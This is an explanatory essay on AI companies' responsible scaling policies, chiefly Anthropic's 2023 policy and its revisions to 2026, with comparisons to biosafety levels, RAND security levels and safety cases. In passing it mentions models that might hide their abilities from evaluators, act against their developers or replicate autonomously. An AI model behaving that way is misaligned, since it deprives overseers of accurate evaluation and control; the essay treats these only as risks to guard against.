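The second argument was that an RSP would make a company prioritize its safety work. A company that only promises to be careful can spend its money on whichever safety work it likes, but an RSP requires it to work out which dangerous ability will probably come next, which protection it lacks, and how long that protection will take to build. If models will soon be able to help with biological weapons and the company's security is poor, it has to improve security first or stop scaling. Karnofsky wanted policies that would force companies to work urgently on protections, and he listed this first among the goals of 2023 as he saw them. The threat of a pause only has this effect on staff who believe the company would carry it out.

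The third argument was that RSPs would be practice for binding rules. The team hoped for industry-wide standards, outside audits, national regulation and eventually international enforcement, possibly through treaties or sanctions. Each would require answers to tedious questions, such as which tests to run and how often, and companies could try out answers faster than a legislature could. Governments could then draw on these practices and hire the people who had developed them. The team did not want lawmakers to just copy what companies had chosen, and thought outsiders would probably want higher standards.

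### If rivals keep going

If a careful company stops scaling, a careless one might take the lead. ARC Evals therefore suggested an exception. A developer's policy could allow it to keep scaling in some scenarios where its own rules would otherwise require it to stop. The developer would first have to believe that the risk from other developers' scaling was unacceptably high and have exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. While it continued, it would have to work with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself.

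A company using the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to say plainly that AI systems, including its own, posed a catastrophic risk now, and not just in a hypothetical future. It therefore could not use the exception quietly while telling officials that everything was under control. These disclosures were presumably meant to make companies reluctant to use the exception.

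But the team did not say that the company had to tell the public. It also left the company to judge its own rivals, which could go wrong even if everyone were honest. If two companies each considered the other reckless, both could invoke the clause, ask for regulation, and continue to build models that they admitted were unsafe. They would at least have warned governments, but the clause would help only if governments were able and willing to act quickly.

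### What became of the hopes

In September 2023 the team thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December and Google DeepMind followed in May, so the prediction was fairly accurate about the number of policies. Barnes had reservations about their strength. She told AXRP that Anthropic had made clear, hard commitments about when it would stop scaling, but that OpenAI's section on security, as she remembered it, read more like a promise to have good security than a promise to stop without it. She had not read Google DeepMind's policy closely.

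The team expected that outsiders would next compare and criticise the policies while the companies gained experience in following them. Both happened, though the team made some of the comparisons itself. The companies also adopted the team's kind of test. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reported that its model had failed all 100 attempts at autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) tasks, although it completed some of the steps.

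More testing did not settle what counts as crossing the threshold. In March 2025, the preprint *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) used the team's definition of ARA and reported the finding stated in its title. But copying is only one part of ARA, and a model that can copy itself may still be unable to pay for a server or cope when something goes wrong. If a company's policy had mentioned only "self-replication", people could have disputed whether such a model crossed its threshold.

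The hope that company practice would feed into law also came true, and by 2025 law was influencing company practice too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for developers, draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and less on the companies' own policies.

The commitment to pause held up less well. GovAI reports that Anthropic, the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, mainly justified its 2026 rewrite by arguing that if it slowed down to build protections and its rivals did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. In 2023, ARC Evals had treated this situation as an emergency that a company would have to declare to its government, rather than as a reason to change the policy itself. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees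 had told him, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

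## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which critics later held up as a firm promise, took effect on 19 September 2023. In the 22-page document, Anthropic committed to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. It also set out when it would test its models and what staff would do if a test gave a worrying result. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained the policy to governments at the Bletchley Park summit that autumn.

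### Drafting and approval

The document has no named authors within Anthropic. Outside the company, ARC Evals and Paul Christiano advised on the tests for autonomous replication. On security, Anthropic consulted people who were writing a report on protecting model weights, including Sella Nevo of the research institute RAND and Dan Lahav of the firm Pattern Labs.

Anthropic also had some experience with red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results out of a model. It had examined a model similar to Claude 2 for dangerous biological abilities, while the Alignment Research Center tested the model's autonomy. Both found it below the level that would require stronger safeguards. Models like Claude 2 could repeat dangerous facts that anyone could find with a search engine, and they sometimes supplied facts that were hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be much help.

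Anthropic and biosecurity experts were turning this work into a regular test. They would first decide which attackers and kinds of attack to worry about, then which model abilities would make those attacks much more likely, and finally how to measure those abilities. Anthropic warned that people disagreed about every step. So the policy took effect with a numerical warning threshold for autonomy but none for biological weapons, even though Anthropic had made these weapons its first priority in testing for misuse.

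Anthropic's board formally approved the policy. Anthropic said the board would consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that receives reports on the company's safety work, before approving any change. The trust could advise on changes, but it had no veto under the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened the trust's powers by letting it request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and make the final decision on who would carry them out.

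### What counted as a catastrophe

Anthropic limited the policy to large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI model had to cause the devastation directly, and it had to be devastation that would not have happened without the model. If AI slowly undermined a country's politics, the harm could be enormous and still fall outside the policy. Anthropic considered such indirect harm important but did not try to address it in the policy.

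The policy described two ways a model might cause a catastrophe. Someone could misuse the model, for instance to make a biological weapon, or the model could act on its own in ways nobody intended. The policy based the risk of misuse on how much a model added to what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. A model's rating could therefore fall over time if, say, defences against disease improved.

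In a footnote, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline of what people could already do. Otherwise, each company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's, and safety standards would fall across the industry. This rule matters a great deal for what happened to the policy later.

### The safety levels

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each level includes all the safeguards of the level below. Strictly speaking, the levels refer to safeguards, but people also call a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards an "ASL-3 model".

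| Level | What the model can do | Security for the weights | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic, such as a program that only plays chess | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to be much use (Claude 2) | Keeps out opportunistic attackers | Training to refuse harmful requests, filters, rules for users |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of autonomous replication | Makes theft unlikely for criminals and terrorists, and expensive for states | Expert red-teaming that finds no serious danger, automatic monitoring, fast repairs |
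| ASL-4 (an early guess) | Is the main source of danger in a field such as cyberattacks, or can survive and spread in the real world, or greatly speeds up AI research | Makes theft prohibitively costly even for a state with help from many employees and from the model | Strong evidence that the model will not work against its developers, automatic shutdown, outside audits |

A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous ability, or if someone could elicit it for less than 1% of the model's training cost. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore did not keep it below ASL-3, because someone who stole the model could remove the refusals for less than that. Anthropic did consider refusals when deciding whether to offer the model to users.

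The policy set a demanding test for that decision. World-class experts would spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model with all its safeguards switched on, and Anthropic could release the model only if they failed. Anthropic itself pointed out that this differs from the promise many companies make to red-team their models, because a company can keep that promise and still release a model whatever the red team finds.

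The red team would also have to test every form in which Anthropic offered the model. If the company planned to publish the weights, the testers would get them and could strip out the safeguards. Anthropic thought a model might be unable to pass under those conditions, so the rule came close to a ban on publishing an ASL-3 model's weights. The policy also left room for exceptions that widened access. For example, Anthropic might give a small group of vetted cancer researchers access to biological abilities that it kept from everyone else.

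### Why Anthropic defined only the next level

Anthropic set out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but offered only a guess about ASL-4. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which deal with microbes that already exist, the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic expected any detailed rules for these systems to look wrong soon, and compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it".

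Anthropic promised to stay one level ahead, so that there would always be rules for its next model. It would define the abilities that called for ASL-4, and the tests for them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and it would do the same for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model.

This was a sensible way to avoid writing bad rules, but it put off the hardest decisions until strict rules would disrupt Anthropic's plans the most. By the time Anthropic had to define ASL-4, it might be close to building such a model and would know which of its plans a strict definition would delay. Waiting could also leave too little time to prepare. Anthropic thought the ASL-3 requirements might begin to matter within a year or two, while the security it envisaged for ASL-4 would probably take several years to plan and require new research. It published its early guess about ASL-4 partly so that preparations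 could begin.

Anthropic also warned that testing might get harder, because an ASL-4 model could be aware enough to hide its abilities from evaluators and because it would be hard to predict what a large group of such models might do together.

### The test schedule and the safety buffer

Anthropic would test a model at every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, because staff keep improving a finished model with fine-tuning and better tools. The tests had a sixfold safety buffer, so a model that only just reached the warning threshold would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

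Suppose that models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so that the alarm belongs at 100.

1. Evaluators test a model at 99 units. It just misses the alarm, and training continues.
2. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at 396 units. This time the model raises the alarm.
3. The dangerous level is still 204 units away. The model could grow by another half before reaching it.

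This is the worst case. A model tested at 30 units, by contrast, would face its next test at 120, with a fivefold margin left. The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. With a buffer of only three, the dangerous level would lie at 300 units, and the worst-case model would pass it between its first and second tests without anyone knowing. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the fourfold interval so that training could safely continue during evaluations, which can be slow because evaluators may need to fine-tune the model first.

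Better fine-tuning and tools use up part of the same buffer. In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements were worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year. At that rate, three months of improvements are worth a factor of about 1.3. A model that had grown almost fourfold in almost three months would have used up about 5.3 of its sixfold buffer. If the tests were six months apart, the figure would be about 6.9, which exceeds the buffer, and the model could become dangerous before the next test.

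In October 2024, Anthropic released version 2.0, which lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had made its teams focus on how often they tested rather than how well, and that nobody could yet predict the size of a buffer with any confidence. In a review of the policy's first year, it also reported that its latest round of tests had finished three days late. More seriously, it had not designed the tests in one area to establish a sixfold buffer, and had relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the extra risk minimal. That may well be right for the models of 2024, but a buffer of unknown size can't be relied on for protection.

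### When a model raised the alarm

If the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't, it would pause and look more closely at the model. What it did next depended on what it found:

- If the test was too sensitive and the model was nowhere near the next level, Anthropic would write better tests, change the policy with the board's approval, and resume training.
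- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already reached the next level during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights. The chief executive and the head of information security would help decide whether it was dangerous enough to delete. Afterwards the company would work out what had gone wrong and change the policy.
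- If a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check how existing customers were using it. In an emergency it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving them.

Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw a model from customers. The weak point is that a company that has just paused an expensive training run has a strong incentive to decide that its test was too sensitive. The board had to approve the new tests, which is some protection, but nobody outside the company did.

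### The autonomy test

Anthropic was much more precise about autonomous replication. It described five placeholder tasks that it would use if it had to test a model immediately. They involved ordinary programming, exploiting weak security on practice systems and retraining a small language model. Each should take a competent human expert two to eight hours. The model would get ten attempts at each task, with a computing budget of about $1,000 per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's work. The whole test could cost up to about $50,000.

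A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it triggered a warning if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic counted a single success as a pass because it reasoned that if a model can do something occasionally, its developers can probably make it do so reliably without much trouble.

A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing ten times in a row, so it passes a given task about 65% of the time. With five tasks, it needs to pass at least three. The chance of exactly three passes is about 34%, of four about 31%, and of five about 12%, for a total of about 77%.

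| Success rate per attempt | Chance of passing a task | Chance of raising the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The repeated attempts make the test much more sensitive. With only one attempt at each task, as in the experiment Kinniment and colleagues published in August, a model with a 10% success rate would trigger the alarm less than 1% of the time.

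The table assumes that all the tasks are equally hard for the model and that its results on them are independent. Real models are more uneven, and one that always succeeds at two of the tasks and never at the other three would not reach the alarm threshold, however often evaluators repeated the test. With so few tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones Anthropic chooses, and it expected to change them substantially.

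Anthropic did change them without first formally updating the policy, and acknowledged in its 2024 review that the policy could be read as requiring such an update. It also found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated a model.

Version 2.0 made a larger change. Anthropic had concluded that a model with this degree of autonomy would not need ASL-3 safeguards after all, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" at which it would test further and speed up its preparations. The threshold was the most exact in the original policy and easy to check, but Anthropic now thought it was in the wrong place. The company had chosen it partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the danger.

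### Preparing for a pause

Anthropic said it would "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", because a promise to pause means little if keeping it would bankrupt the company. During a pause it would work on the missing safeguards, and its partners would keep access to the models they already had. It did not say how long a pause it could afford or how much money it would set aside, so outsiders couldn't tell how well prepared it was.

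Anthropic hoped the prospect of a pause would also encourage safety work even when no pause was needed, because a company that can only build its next model after solving a safety problem has a commercial reason to solve it. If other companies adopted the same rule, Anthropic hoped they would compete to solve such problems first, in what it called a "race to the top".

A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was to make sure that the company carried out its commitments, and to report to the board and the trust every quarter, listing any shortcomings. Anthropic also promised to write its rules into its contracts with the companies that distribute its models, and to give employees a way to report violations anonymously by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic would publish test results where possible after releasing a model, but it did not promise to publish the officer's reports.

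The policy made one exception, for an "extreme emergency" in which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe very soon, when AI could help stop it. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible.

This was much narrower than the exception ARC Evals proposed a week later, which would apply whenever other developers' scaling was dangerous enough and the company had exhausted its other options. Version 2.0 came much closer to that proposal. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger, a kind of reasoning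 the company had rejected in its 2023 footnote on rivals' models. Anthropic would also have to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the American government to act.

### Defining ASL-4 in time

On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to stay one level ahead. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to review all its thresholds each time it moved to stronger safeguards. Within two months it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

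The timing looks bad, because the promise lapsed just before it would have applied. The argument is still reasonable. A model can be alarmingly good at biology and poor at AI research, and a single number does not describe such a model well. Anthropic had also done part of the work. Version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025, required ASL-4 security for any model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI progress. But Anthropic still planned to explain the ASL-4 safeguards "in a future update".

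Anthropic never gave that explanation. Version 3.0, of February 2026, contains no ASL-4 standards, and GovAI notes that Anthropic had never clearly defined them. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made them easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Leaving the definition until late had created the risk of such a weak definition. Anthropic deserves some credit for avoiding that, although it ended up with no definition.

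### Putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place

This promise fared best. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping with chemical or biological weapons. It had no proof that the risk was high. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results.

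The policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did. Holden Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of the policy. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that without something very like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers prioritized filters that block dangerous questions and answers, largely because the policy required that resistance. Many departments then had to cooperate to keep the filters running, handle customers' complaints and decide who should be exempt. Karnofsky wasn't sure the result was worth the effort, which makes his account a little more convincing.

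Security is a more doubtful case, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in version 2.2, which took effect in the same month as the ASL-3 safeguards. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. It argued that people who wanted help with a weapon were more likely to get it through a jailbreak than from a stolen model, and that few employees were capable of stealing one.

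According to Karnofsky, some people had believed Anthropic was aiming to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. He thought this was unrealistic in the time available. The ASL-3 standard that Anthropic met was therefore different from the one these people had in mind.

### The pledge to pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contained the pledge. In it, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it recommended for the whole industry, and moved the strongest safeguards to the second group. Anthropic's main argument was that a company pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace of development.

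Anthropic's other reasons were that the evidence about dangerous abilities was so ambiguous that a pause might not persuade anyone else, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. It also said that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards future models would need, and cited RAND's finding that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Karnofsky reported that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required protection ready by then without something close to a pause, possibly one lasting years.

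Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. News reports focused largely on competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

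Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The first claim is correct. The second fits version 2.0 well but version 1.0 badly, because the original exception was for an extreme emergency, not ordinary competition. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause by itself for a significant time because of such a policy. If he is right, Anthropic would not have kept the 2023 pledge as written, even though people relied on it.

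GovAI took a position between the two sides. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. But it also thought the pledge had made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. In its view, an actual pause would have given everyone else a credible warning, and would have alarmed people more than a report in which the company admits a high risk and then defends the release. It worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reporting that came with it.

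Anthropic has kept part of the pledge, with conditions. It still promises to delay a very powerful model if it clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the model is safe. It also promises to do so if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances.

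Anthropic used that freedom in November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks. It was also moving technical staff to safety work and building computer systems to better protect its model weights. Amodei (2026) announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". He described the six-week delay as proactive, not a response to a particular danger, so management chose it without a test result forcing the decision.

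## Biosafety levels and other models from safety engineering

Anthropic based its numbered safety levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The comparison made its policy easy to explain, but biosafety levels deal mainly with accidents. An AI developer also has to worry about theft and about abilities in its models that it hasn't discovered yet. Computer security and the engineering of nuclear plants and aircraft were more useful for those problems.

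### The four levels

A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of precautions for laboratory work with microbes. There are four, and each adds to the one below. Lab Manager's *What Are Biosafety Levels?*, the University of Richmond's *BSL designations* and Cal State San Bernardino's *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents* give these examples and requirements, among others:

| Level | Example | What the laboratory needs |
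|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Standard good practice on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, self-closing doors, and safety cabinets for many procedures |
| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Two sets of doors, controlled ventilation and filtered air |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | A separate building or isolated zone with its own air supply, special cabinets or full-body suits, and a shower on the way out |

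BSL-4 suits hold air at high pressure so that it flows out through any tear, according to a training course from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency.

Choosing a biosafety level requires a risk assessment of the particular experiment, because the same microbe may need different levels depending on what researchers do with it, in what volume and at what concentration. Lab Manager revised its guide in September 2026 partly to make this clear. Michigan Tech's *Biosafety Levels for Management of Biological Organisms* explains that a university's biosafety committee can help researchers with the assessment and review it.

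American laboratories get the levels from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a manual that the CDC publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal medical research agency. The foreword to the sixth edition describes the manual as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document", though it acknowledges that some people use it as one. Federal agencies also issue binding regulations, and the editors adjusted their recommendations to fit them.

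Institutions can add their own rules. Under Texas A&M University-Commerce's *Biosafety Laboratory Manual Requirements*, each laboratory must keep the committee's approval letter and its last three years of inspection reports. According to LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level*, the European Union defined the levels in a directive, so they are part of the law there.

### The moratorium of 1974

The CDC first published its biosafety manual in 1984. About a decade earlier, biologists had stopped some of their own research and then agreed that containment should match the hazard.

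In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms into recombinant DNA. Some worried about what would happen if a modified microbe escaped. After a scientific meeting in June 1973, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll raised the issue in a letter, and in April 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences met under the biochemist Paul Berg. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, the committee recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, a permanent advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health, and a conference.

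Scientists, physicians and policymakers held that conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. They agreed almost unanimously that every experiment needed adequate containment, and sorted experiments into four classes of risk, from minimal to high, with stricter containment for each higher class. Besides physical barriers, they recommended biological ones, such as putting the new DNA into bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They also expected the containment required for each hazard to change as containment methods improved. With these rules in place, the moratorium ended and research resumed.

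Asilomar is in some ways a better precedent for AI than the later biosafety levels, because its participants were writing rules for organisms that nobody had made yet. But they stopped work before writing the rules, which is closer to what the Future of Life Institute asked of AI laboratories in March 2023. A responsible scaling policy instead lets a developer continue until a test result requires it to stop.

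The biologists also had a way to end their moratorium, because they could contain most of the experiments with methods they already had or could soon develop. ARC Evals had warned that developers of the most dangerous AI models might have no such way to end a pause.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea Anthropic borrowed from biosafety levels was that safeguards should be proportionate to risk. A laboratory doesn't need airtight suits to grow harmless bacteria, and a developer doesn't need to protect a chess program from foreign spies. A scheme that never required the strictest safeguards would be useless, but companies would have a strong reason to reject one that required them for every model.

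Anthropic also kept the idea that a level is a set of safeguards. The hazard can then change without anyone rewriting the level, so Anthropic could lower a model's rating as defences improved.

But biologists assign a level to a piece of work, while Anthropic assigned one to a model, which is a coarser unit. The policy partly made up for this by treating possession and use separately and by allowing special access for vetted researchers. The same model could then need different precautions depending on who used it, an idea that would be familiar to biologists.

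### What does not carry over

Laboratories generally know which microbe they are about to handle. Anthropic conceded that it could not know future models in this way. Its promise to stay one level ahead meant that there would always be rules for the next model, but nobody could tell which level that model belonged to until it was at least partly trained and evaluators had tested it.

The promise also did not settle what to do when the evidence is unclear. Biosafety has a rule for some of these cases. If a newly found microbe closely resembles one that requires BSL-4, laboratories handle it at BSL-4 until they have the data to reassign it. In 2023 Anthropic did the reverse by default, keeping a new model at ASL-2 until a test showed warning signs.

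Under the biologists' rule, Anthropic might have needed ASL-3 security before training the successor to Claude 2, since it thought there was a real risk that the next generation would qualify as ASL-3. That would have been expensive and perhaps unnecessary. But in May 2025 Anthropic turned on ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low, much as a cautious biologist would have done.

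The next difference is that copied model weights work on any sufficiently powerful computer. Microbes also multiply, but the Asilomar scientists could choose bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and nobody has an equivalent safeguard for weights. Copying the weights also saves a thief nearly all the cost of a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reports that GPT-4 had cost $78 million to train, and estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

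Biosafety levels don't help much against a thief who studies the building for weeks or bribes an employee. CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Level Criteria* ranks the levels by how well they protect staff, the environment and the community. Air filters and double doors work well against drifting microbes, but they aren't designed to stop someone who plans a way around them.

Laboratories also answer to someone other than the researcher who wants to run the experiment. Anthropic set its own standard in its 2023 policy, and no outsider enforced it. The difference is easy to exaggerate, because a university's biosafety committee is part of the university, much as Anthropic's board is part of Anthropic, and the American biosafety manual is only advice. But committees can check a laboratory against a manual that more than 200 outside professionals helped to prepare, and in some places inspectors or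 courts can enforce the rules.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, designed a scale for security against theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
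|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | The routine operations of leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
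| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when customers are using the model |

To decide which defences belonged at each level, the researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessed passwords to military takeover. With the experts' help, they scored each method from 1 to 5 on how feasible it was for each class of attacker. They then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that had planned only for criminals might not have considered them.

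Strong security in one place does not make up for weak security in another. Even if a company encrypts its main copy of the weights perfectly, an attacker can still steal them from a forgotten second copy, or by using a $180 cable that gives remote control of a computer. RAND therefore called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND's scale measures how good a company's security is. RAND explicitly left open how dangerous a model has to be before it needs SL3 or SL4. Safety frameworks linked dangerous abilities to security in general terms, but RAND found that they had not yet set out concrete plans for that security. The scale and the frameworks therefore complemented each other, and Google DeepMind used RAND's levels in its own framework.

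The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, so the upper levels in the table are less certain. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also considered the weights insecure unless a company cut access to a few dozen employees at most, but others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

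In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* made a first attempt to turn SL5 into a list of requirements. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware, so a developer that waited for a dangerous test result before starting on them would be years late.

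A rival who learns how a company trained its model may be able to build a similar one without stealing the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to this knowledge, which a person can sometimes pass on in a short conversation.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies write them in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, typically for a regulator who can reject the argument.

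Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to the public and has to show that it won't give anyone serious help with a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the model lacks the ability, which would require poor test results and reason to believe that the evaluators got the model's best performance. Or it could accept that the model has the ability and argue that its safeguards will keep users, and anyone who steals the model, from exploiting it. A reviewer can check each step of either argument. A new way around the filters would defeat the argument from safeguards but not the argument from inability.

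Under a capability threshold, a developer may continue unless a test indicates danger. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which may not continue until it has made a convincing argument that the model is safe. The two rules usually lead to the same decision when test results are clear. When results are ambiguous, the developer can usually continue under a threshold but not under a safety case.

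The early frameworks relied mostly on thresholds but also drew on safety cases. Anthropic expected that its higher levels might require "affirmative evidence of a model's safety", which it said was generally not possible to produce in 2023. Google DeepMind also made some use of safety cases. Researchers have since tried to write them for particular dangers, including cyberattacks and models that work against their developers, but unpredictable new abilities still make a rigorous case hard to write.

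A more basic problem is that whoever writes a safety case wants permission to proceed, so the method depends heavily on a reviewer who is competent and free to refuse. An AI company that writes and approves its own safety case under a voluntary framework loses much of the benefit, though it may still gain something by finding gaps in its reasoning.

### Campos and the missing risk tolerance

In October 2023, a month after the first responsible scaling policies appeared, Simeon Campos of SaferAI complained that the policies fell well short of ordinary risk management. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) later set out the case in detail in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They found that the companies' frameworks had no well-defined risk tolerance, did not quantify risks even roughly, and did not search for risks systematically.

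A risk tolerance is the most risk that an organisation or a society is willing to accept. American aviation regulators, for example, set the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. Anthropic's policy specified how bad a catastrophe had to be, but not how likely it could be before the company would stop. A model needed stronger safeguards if it "substantially" increased the risk, and two honest people could differ by a factor of a hundred on how large an increase that meant.

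Campos and colleagues wanted developers to derive their thresholds from the tolerance. In an invented example, a developer accepts a 1 per cent chance per year of a certain kind of attack. It estimates that a model with a given test score would create a 5 per cent chance without safeguards. The safeguards then have to remove at least 80 per cent of the risk. If the next model would create a 20 per cent chance, they have to remove at least 95 per cent. If the developer can't build safeguards that good, it has to keep the model less capable.

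Any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. A framework that specifies only a threshold and some safeguards therefore still implies a tolerance, but outsiders can't tell what it is. Campos and colleagues feared that the accepted risk could then gradually rise as models improved, without anyone deciding to accept more.

Campos and colleagues also criticized how the early frameworks searched for risks. The frameworks started from a short list of dangers, and a test for a listed danger won't find an unlisted one. Campos and colleagues wanted experts, including outsiders, to explore each model without a fixed list. They gave the example of a model that can read very long texts, which might help with a biological weapon by using documents a user gives it, even if it learned little about the subject in training. A developer that had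 only considered knowledge from training would have missed this risk.

The natural reply is that nobody in 2023 could have estimated the probabilities. Aviation regulators have extensive records of flights and accidents, but there was no record of AI catastrophes. Even the experts Anthropic consulted disagreed about how a biological weapons attack would unfold. An estimate made under these conditions might have been little better than a guess and could have made a company look more careful than it was.

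This is a good reply to the demand for precise estimates, and Campos and colleagues partly accept it. For now, they would let developers describe the harm in words and attach a probability only to the whole scenario. They would estimate that probability by breaking the scenario into steps and asking experts about each one. For instance, experts might say which hacking task a model would have to master before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. The answers would still be opinions, but other people could examine and dispute them.

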